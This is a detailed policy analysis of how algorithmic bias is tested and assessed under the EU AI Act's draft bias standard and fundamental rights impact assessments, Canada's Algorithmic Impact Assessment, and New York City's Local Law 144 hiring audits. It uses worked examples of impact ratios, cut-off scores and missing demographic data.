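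The standard may also give little help with obtaining the data. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), James Davenport, who leads the drafting group, gave two reasons why the group was not then standardising the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias, which have since moved to Article 4a. The rules conditionally permit this use but do not require it, and the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary". If that has not changed, the company could have ethnic origin on its list of risks but no agreed way to establish when it may collect the data to test for that risk.

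### Why the tolerance has to come first

The Ghent company's test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, described in the previous section, gives different answers depending on the measure.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.3 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
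| False discovery rate | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 |

With a tolerance of five points, the tool passes on the first two measures and fails on the other three. A company that chooses its measures and tolerance after seeing these results can report only accuracy and false positives. It could also keep the selection rate and raise its tolerance to ten points. If it had committed to selection rates and five points beforehand, its file would contain a failed test, and the company would have to improve the tool or explain why it released the tool anyway.

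A company can get a passing result by repeating a test, just as it can by changing the measure. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 23% for women, an impact ratio of 0.77, and the company requires at least 0.8. In a sample of 200 men and 200 women, the tool would still pass by chance about 40% of the time. If the company ran three tests on fresh samples, it would have about a 78% chance of passing at least one. The dated tolerance therefore needs to be combined with the Act's requirement to keep all test reports, including those for failed tests.

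Napolitano adds that the draft's tests require a provider to show that its system is acceptable, instead of presuming it is until someone proves otherwise. This matters most for small groups. For example, suppose a tool is tested on 50 men and 50 women and selects 15 men and 10 women. A conventional significance test would find no significant difference, because a ten-point gap could easily arise by chance in groups this small. But the provider could not show that the true gap is below five points either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from women being seven points ahead to men being 27 points ahead. If the provider must prove acceptability, it fails and has to collect more data.

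A provider can still choose a generous tolerance at the start, and equality law sets no fixed threshold that an authority could cite to object.

### Outputs that pass and interviews that don't

The draft requires tests of data and outputs but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes, which for a recruitment tool are who gets interviews and jobs.

Suppose a later version of the Ghent tool proposes everyone who scores 50 or more. The company has committed to an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and again tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

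| Cut-off score | Men at or above it | Women at or above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 270 | 205 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 |

The tool passes comfortably at its own cut-off of 50, and the company records a ratio of 0.90 in the bias profile. The logistics firm receives more applications than it can handle, so it interviews only people who score 70 or more. If its applicants resemble those in the test, it will interview 15% of the men and 7.5% of the women. Women will then be half as likely as men to get an interview, even though the profile is accurate and the tool has not changed.

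The company could have discovered this by testing outputs at several cut-offs. An authority reading the profile could ask why the company tested only one. The company could also tell customers in its instructions which cut-offs it had tested. However, no output test would detect a recruiter who makes exceptions for men scoring 68 but not for women with the same score.

Outcome tests are harder to require before a sale, because a new tool has no customers and so no interviews to count. Once the tool is in use, the employer holds the records. The standard could still require providers to collect interview counts by sex from their customers after, say, six months. As long as such tests are optional, a provider can complete its bias profile without knowing whom its customers interviewed.

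### Where the standard stands

The first finished standard for the AI Act covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI, the British standards body, links it to Article 17 of the Act in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). A company that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for bias in its data, which falls under Article 10.

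The bias standard is at an earlier stage. Dutch readers could comment on the draft until 24 November 2026, according to NEN's *Draft standards open for comments*, a list kept by the Dutch standards body. The draft must still be approved, published and cited before it gives providers a presumption of conformity. The draft quality management standard failed to win enough approval at its first public enquiry and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It was cited about nine months after that enquiry closed. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited around the end of August 2027, three months before the duties begin.

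The standard could arrive sooner under a temporary rule described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A draft approved at the enquiry skips the final vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version. If the rule applies to this standard, an objection to the optional outcome tests might have to wait for a second edition, while providers rely on the first.

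### Who should settle what is fair

Davis and Schmidt object that the Act leaves difficult questions of value to bodies with mainly technical expertise. An engineer can measure whether a kettle gets too hot to touch, but not whether a gap in selection rates is justified. The bodies can answer such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among people with opposed interests, which may be impossible. They also risk writing a text too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

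Critics also object to who does the drafting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Outsiders cannot easily check how these members influence the text, because the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on it and don't publish the minutes. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission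 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission could instead write the contested rules itself, as "common specifications". Yeung and Shaw argue for this in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make a public institution answerable for the choice, though the Commission would still have to choose among the same incompatible metrics.

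In practice the draft leaves most of that choice to providers. Napolitano objects that companies will decide what is fair and that the people affected will never learn which measure a company chose or what it considered acceptable. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public platform where companies would display their fairness metrics and yearly self-audits. By contrast, only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile.

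The draft is defensible. A single compulsory metric would suit some uses badly, since the right measure depends on the harm. Investigators can at least inspect a choice that a company has justified, dated and recorded. Without the profile, they would have to use old emails to reconstruct whatever reasons the company had.

How useful this is depends on how strictly authorities interpret the duty to justify. If they accept any written reason, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity with a poor metric and a paragraph defending it. If they treat a poor reason as a failure to follow the standard, the presumption no longer applies and they can examine the choice of metric on its merits.

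## Impact assessments: Canada's published record and Europe's fundamental rights assessments

An impact assessment is a written prediction of the harm a system might do. The organisation that plans to use it answers questions about the system's purpose, the people it will affect, how serious a mistake would be and how staff will prevent one. Unlike a bias test, which compares results between groups, an impact assessment may contain no measurements. Canada's federal government has required impact assessments since 2019, and the AI Act will require some deployers to write them.

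An assessment can cover things that a test leaves out. For the hypothetical welfare office in the first section, it might record that a flag suspends payments for four weeks and that many recipients could not pay their rent without them. It might also record which alternatives the office rejected and why, which a court would consider when deciding whether indirect discrimination was justified. But staff can complete the assessment by writing that they expect no difference between the groups, even if nobody has counted the errors.

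### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The current version, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, with points for each answer.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
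|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for departments, weighted each question by its relative importance, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Using personal data, for example, adds points. Questions about data can add slightly more to the total than questions about effects on people's rights, health and income, so a high score may mean that a system handles sensitive data rather than that its decisions are especially harmful.

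The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) to 50%, Level III (high) to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything higher.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points, just under 80%, the department gets no deduction, the same as if it had none. With 62, it gets the full deduction, which lowers the score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves the system to Level II.

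The level determines what the department must do next. Higher levels require stricter peer review, in which experts examine the system, and more human involvement in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice, testing, monitoring of outcomes and a way for people to challenge decisions.

Staff who do not know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that has never checked how its system performs for disabled people could receive a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

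Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. They must publish the final version on a government website, and they may have to produce evidence for their answers on request.

### An unemployment benefit system at Level I

One published assessment covers a machine-learning system that helps sort work on claims for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the system give a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score earned no deduction, so the final score is also 30, which is Level I under the version of the questionnaire then in use.

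At that level the department did not have to get a peer review, notify claimants or carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, ethnic origins and other characteristics. Peer review and the gender-based analysis are the checks most likely to reveal that a score is too low. A department that underestimates the risks in its answers can therefore avoid the reviews that might have corrected those answers.

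The written answers are more informative than the score. The department explains that the process prioritizes active claims and that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. This suggests where unequal treatment could arise. If the system wrongly left a claim without a recalculation, the mistake would last longest for people who did not know they could ask, perhaps because they speak little English or French.

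To find out whether this happens, an investigator would need to recalculate a sample of claims that officers had not recalculated and compare the errors by language, age and sex. The score of 30 can't replace that comparison because it adds up answers about the system's design, data and effects. It would be the same if mistakes were twice as common among older claimants, as long as the department did not know.

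### What Canada's record includes

Soon after the rules took effect, departments had submitted only one assessment, which the Treasury Board had written, according to *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* in the trade publication Research Money. By 2024 the total was 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. That is a small number for a national government after five years of a compulsory scheme. The number of systems that needed an assessment is unknown, so the low total doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, but the published assessments probably leave out many of the government's automated systems.

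In its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Government of Canada identified further gaps in its rules. The rules then addressed bias in data but not bias arising from the model. A department could have followed them by checking that its records represented women and men fairly, without checking whether the model treated them differently. The rules also did not require departments to publish anything about peer reviews, and were unclear about when departments had to release their assessments.

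In 2023, Canada updated the questionnaire to make departments evaluate effects on particular groups, including by gender and age, and the current instructions specify when to publish. However, the mitigation questions about data quality concern a department's processes for keeping data representative and unbiased. A department can earn points for having such a process regardless of its test results, so a good mitigation score is not evidence that the system treats groups equally.

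The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, also warns that scores from such tools can create new risks when people misread them, especially without guidance. "Level I" means that a department's answers about its own system added up to a low number, but an official might reasonably take it to mean that the government has found the system harmless. The written answers are still valuable, because journalists and researchers can compare what a department believed about its system with what later happened.

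### Who must write an assessment in Europe

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, unless the system is used in critical infrastructure. A recital lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services. The requirement also covers any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

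Most private employers do not have to write a fundamental rights assessment. The hypothetical logistics firm that bought the Ghent company's CV-screening tool would not need one, but a city council that bought the same tool would.

| Deployer and use | Assessment under Article 27? |
|---|---|
| City council ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Private logistics firm ranking job applicants | No |
| Bank scoring borrowers | Yes |
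| The same bank ranking job applicants | No |
| The same bank detecting financial fraud | No |
| Insurer setting prices for life or health policies | Yes |

A biased tool harms the applicants it wrongly rejects in the same way whether the employer is a council or a logistics firm. The exclusion of private employers that provide no public service saves small companies paperwork, but it applies however many people the employer hires. In recruitment, the assessments will therefore mainly cover the public sector.

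### What the assessment must contain

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions, lists the required elements in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The city council might answer as follows.

| Required element | Possible answer from the council |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The tool ranks applications for office jobs before a recruiter reads them |
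| Period and frequency of use | Three years, for about 40 vacancies a year |
| People likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly women, older people and those with career breaks |
| Specific risks of harm | The tool may give lower scores to people who took parental leave |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads every application the tool ranks low |
| Measures if the harm occurs | The council stops using the tool and reviews past rejections |

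The last element must include arrangements for complaints, according to *Article 27*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The council could give sincere and sensible answers to all of these elements without having to count anything. If the tool proposed women at two-thirds the rate of men, as in the earlier example, the council might not know, because the provider need not report this in its instructions.

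The council knows some things the provider does not, such as which cut-off score it will use, which can greatly affect the tool's impact ratio. A council that planned to interview only people scoring above 70 could say so in its assessment and ask the provider for results at that cut-off. Article 27 doesn't oblige it to ask, but an authority that compared the assessment with the provider's technical documentation would see that nobody had tested the tool at the council's cut-off.

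The list also omits whether the council needs the tool at all. FRA recommends ending every assessment by asking this, and whether the benefits justify the risks compared with ways of achieving the same goal without AI. The Court of Justice asked CHEZ much the same question about its electricity meters. An assessment that answered it would give a court evidence on justification, which neither a confusion matrix nor the minimum contents required by Article 27 provide.

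A deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. Fifty councils using the same tool would then not each have to write one from scratch. A report on a trial of the Dutch government's own rights assessment for algorithms recommended closer coordination between municipalities that use the same algorithms (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). Each council would still need to check the shared text against its own applicants and practices. A deployer must also update the assessment when it considers that any element of it has changed.

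### Who will see it

The deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't need the authority's approval to start using the system. The EU's public database will contain a summary of the findings, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only public bodies have to register their use of a system there, so a bank's assessment of its credit scoring will apparently go only to the authority. Canadian departments, by contrast, must publish the full results.

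The official template is still a draft, which the AI Office published on 16 November 2026, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the list in Article 27 and comes with an explanatory notice. The Commission is accepting public comments until 15 January 2027 and has asked for deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version once the assessment duty starts in December 2027.

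### What organisations do now

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA's researchers conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Twenty-six were with organisations that developed or used such systems, and twelve were with outside experts. None of the 26 organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks.

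Some had looked for discrimination. One employer measured whether its system was biased by gender or age. This raised awareness, but the employer introduced no new process, measure or policy as a result. Two audits of a system that assesses prisoners' behaviour concluded that there was no bias related to the variables it used. Even if that is correct, the system's error rates could still differ between groups of prisoners.

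Others relied on assumptions. An organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin said its "unspoken premise" was that the system did not compromise the right to asylum or to non-discrimination. With a written assessment, someone would at least have had to state that premise and sign it. One developer said it had not written internal guidelines on fundamental rights because customers had shown too little interest in the subject. If that is common, a legal duty on customers could change what developers measure, because customers would have to start asking them about fundamental rights.

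The interviewees also named few rights beyond privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and no interviewee in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, although people can be biased too and may simply accept what a system recommends.

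The sample is too small to represent European practice, and the interviews took place almost three years before the duty begins. Organisations may prepare better once they have a template and a deadline. But those with the weakest procedures were probably less willing to be interviewed. FRA also notes that some public bodies in the Dutch trial lacked the expertise to carry out an assessment, and a template alone won't give them that expertise.

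### Why a data protection assessment is not enough

Many organisations already write a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The logistics firm would probably need one for its CV-screening tool. The assessment should by law also consider rights other than data protection, including non-discrimination.

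In practice it seldom does so in any depth, according to *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research ethics team. The note advises researchers applying for EU funding and is not official EU guidance. Mantelero finds that people who assess other rights in this way tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The logistics firm might show that it stores CVs securely, deletes them on time and collects no more than it needs, and its tool could still reject women at a higher rate than men.

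This weakness matters most for private employers, because the data protection assessment may be the only one they write. It could also affect the new fundamental rights assessments, because the amended Article 27 of the EU AI Act lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. That avoids duplication when the earlier document examined discrimination properly, but otherwise the new one will have the same gap.

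### Rating each right separately

In Mantelero's method, an assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The assessor considers how probable the harm is and how many people it could affect, then how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average the ratings for different rights.

Averaging risk ratings across different rights can hide a serious problem. Suppose a bank rates its credit-scoring system as low risk for privacy, data protection and consumer protection, but very high risk for non-discrimination. If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average is 1.75, which rounds to medium. The bank could then report a medium risk even though it expects serious discrimination. Good data security does not compensate someone who is refused a loan because of their ethnic origin. If each right is rated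 separately, the very high risk stays visible and the bank has to deal with it directly.

Canada's questionnaire has a similar problem because it adds up points across different kinds of harm. But its single score gives officials a simple rule for deciding which systems need closer review, which a list of separate ratings does not. A government that rates each right separately could still have a simple rule if it let the worst rating determine the level of review.

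Separate ratings still depend on the evidence behind them. One bank can base its non-discrimination rating on a comparison of refusals and defaults by sex, while another can choose the same rating by guesswork, so an authority needs to ask for the supporting figures.

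## New York City's hiring audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, has required employers to have an independent bias audit for some of the software they use to choose between job applicants. The auditor must compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software.

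The law matters to Europe because it requires an outside auditor, a measure set by the city and public results, none of which the AI Act requires. A European provider will test its own system, choose the measure and keep the results in a file that the public can't see. The hypothetical Ghent company could choose to report only its tool's accuracy, but New York employers that relied mainly on the same tool would have to publish impact ratios by sex and race.

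### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify applicants, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example of overruling in which recruiters pick ten applicants to interview and a program then removes those who are not a "good fit".

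Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring program. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's opinion and a written test 30% each. The second also gives the score 40% but avoids the audit requirement by giving the recruiter's opinion 45%, even though the program may reject the same people. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and it does not have to register the tool or file its reasons. A European provider that claims an exemption from the AI Act must at least write down its reasoning and register the system.

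The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover software that employers use to search a database of CVs and invite people to apply, however much weight the software carries in the decision. For most jobs, the employer must obtain the audit, not the software provider. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not providers based elsewhere. A provider may still commission an audit and share it with its customers.

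Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process. The notice must explain how to make such a request, but the city's rule does not require the employer to offer an alternative.

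### The required calculation

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of everyone in the sample. A group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who scored above that median, and takes the place of the selection rate:

Impact ratio = group's selection or scoring rate ÷ highest group's selection or scoring rate

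The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. An example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection shows why the combinations matter. In it, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Compared with | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | Men, 54.3% | 0.82 |
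| Asian applicants | 24 | 41.7% | Hispanic applicants, 64.2% | 0.65 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | Hispanic men, 75% | 0.33 |

Women as a whole pass the four-fifths rule, while Asian women score above the median a third as often as Hispanic men.

New York doesn't require auditors to examine age, disability, pregnancy or religion, and they seldom do so voluntarily. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could therefore still have perfect impact ratios. The city's rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

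New York's audit has another weakness for scoring tools. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants, so the median may be far below the score needed for an interview. In the test of the Ghent tool at several cut-offs, the impact ratio was 0.90 at a score of 50 and 0.50 at a score of 70. Only 38% of people reached 50, so the median was below 50. The logistics firm interviewed only people who scored 70 or more, so a New York audit would have measured the gap at a score that had no effect on who got an interview.

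Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet, and it does not adopt the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines. The department confirms in its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an employer need not take any specific action if an audit suggests unequal treatment. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have to rely on other laws and complain to a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights.

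### What the published audits report

The city keeps no public register of audits, so researchers had to search employers' websites for them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits because a report can cover several tools or jobs. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that campaigns for stronger audits. The team published its data and code.

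In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

The earlier study by Wright's team appears more reassuring. According to Gerchick and colleagues, its 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. However, the two studies count different things. A report with about 30 ratios, 4% of them low, contains roughly one low ratio. Most individual ratios can therefore be high even if half of all audits include a low one.

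Auditors did not always follow the formula, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A ratio calculated this way cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1 because the auditors had compared groups with one that was not the most selected. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A, 50% of group B and 42% of group C. Group C's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with group A, but 0.84 if the auditor uses group B. An auditor may have a good reason to use group B, for instance if group A has only a handful of members. But the choice can also move a result across the 0.8 threshold, so prescribing a formula did not remove all of the auditors' discretion.

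### Small groups

Some low ratios are probably due to chance. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, regardless of race or sex, some groups will still have lower selection rates than others. A group selected at a rate below 40% has a ratio below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at 50%. This will almost never happen to a group of 200, but it will happen to a group of 20 about 13% of the time. An audit that compares five groups of 20 with a group selected at 50% has about a 51% chance of showing at least one ratio below 0.8.

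That is close to the 53% of real audits with a low ratio. The match is a coincidence, because real groups vary in size, but it shows that little can be concluded from the 53% figure alone. The result is also consistent with the finding that all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combined group, which divide applicants into more and smaller categories than a comparison by sex.

The impact ratios in the city's examples are just as sensitive to a single person's result. In one example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. In the "culture fit" example, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, giving them a ratio of 1.00. If only two had scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.67.

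The 2% exclusion, a late addition to the rule, is badly suited to this problem because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. The four men make up 2.4% of their sample, so the auditor has to publish their almost meaningless ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900, although the group's selection rate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. A minimum number of people, or a margin of error beside each ratio, would work better.

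### Invented scores and pooled records

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, auditors may use test data instead. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any requirements for test data, although the summary must explain where the data came from.

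Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data, and they could not identify the type in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In some audits, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and in others, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, whatever the tool does to real people. An applicant who saw an impact ratio close to 1 on the employer's website would have no reason to suspect that the scores were random without reading the explanation of the data.

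Historical data can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. These employers, such as a bank and a small retailer, may set different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Retailer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
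| Pooled audit | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

Both companies can publish the ratio of 0.95. The retailer has complied with the rule by contributing its own records, yet women who apply there are half as likely as men to be selected. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on a pooled audit without contributing any records.

Pooling also has advantages, because it gives small employers enough data for a meaningful comparison and can reveal a fault in the tool that no single employer's records would show. The auditor could keep them by publishing the pooled result alongside a separate result for each employer with enough applicants. As it is, Gerchick's team often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

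They also found that different employers had posted reports containing identical results. Audits of tools from HireVue, a recruitment software company, used by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analyses. The cause may be lawful pooling of data, but the 116 audits probably represent fewer than 116 separate tests.

### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

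Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Auditors leave them out of the ratios and report only their number. Missing information affected 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick's team calculated how much these people could change a result. Take a group with N known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x people belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all. The true rate must therefore satisfy:

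S/(N + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (S + x)/(N + x)

The researchers divide both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group, holding that rate fixed, to get a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90.

| Assumption about the 40 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
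|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, none selected | 45/140 = 32.1% | 0.64 |
| All women, all selected | 85/140 = 60.7% | 1.21 |
| Half women, none of these women selected | 45/120 = 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Half women, all of these women selected | 65/120 = 54.2% | 1.08 |

In the extreme case, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 1.21. A ratio above 1 means the tool would select women at a higher rate than men. The range would be slightly wider if the men's rate could change too. For example, if the 40 were 30 women the tool rejected and 10 men it selected, the ratio would be about 0.63.

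Gerchick and colleagues applied the extreme assumption to the real audits that disclosed the number of missing people and found that 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing people were divided between groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Neither percentage estimates how many tools breach the four-fifths rule, because even under the milder assumption, the lower limit is calculated as if the tool treated the missing members of a group as badly as possible. In the example with 20 missing women, the ratio drops below 0.8 only if the tool selected at most two of them (10%), compared with 45% of the women who stated their sex. Such a gap is possible but would need an explanation. The bounds are most useful as a warning against treating 0.90 as a precise measurement, particularly when most applicants are in the unknown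 category.

For the smallest groups, missing race data for even a few people can make the impact ratio meaningless. If an audit includes four applicants recorded as Native Hawaiian and 40 of unknown race, the true selection rate for Native Hawaiian applicants could be almost anything.

The city does not allow employers or auditors to infer missing data on race or sex, for instance from names. This prevents some errors, since names are a poor guide to ethnic origin, but it means employers must rely on what applicants choose to disclose, as European companies will also have to. An auditor could at least publish two things that Local Law 144 does not require: the range next to the reported ratio, as Gerchick's team recommends, and the selection rate of people in the unknown category.

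### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright's team studied compliance from a job applicant's point of view. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants.

Most of the others may have broken no rule. An employer without an audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted its documents where the students did not find them. But it may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or decided that publishing its results was too risky. Someone who sees only the website cannot tell which explanation is true. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count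 the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers have a financial incentive not to publish a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, although the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advert counts separately. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio would help the claimant. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a reason to give the tool slightly less weight and conclude that it needs no audit. If many employers do this, the published results will be better than they would be if every tool in use were audited.

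Auditors have described similar problems. Groves and colleagues interviewed some of them and analysed public comments on the draft rules, in a study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. The auditors had trouble obtaining the data they needed and worried that the vague rules would let companies choose favourable data or comply in form only. The study also found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool and keep characteristics such as age and disability out of the audits.

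A register of tools would solve part of this problem, because New Yorkers can read test results but have no list of the tools that should have them. The AI Act's public database will list recruitment tools, though it need not include their test results.

### The State Comptroller's findings

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a longer account. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the HireVue audits that had identical results.

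The department examined 32 companies with published audits and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Department staff had largely ignored their own formal investigation procedures and had not asked the city's technology office for help.

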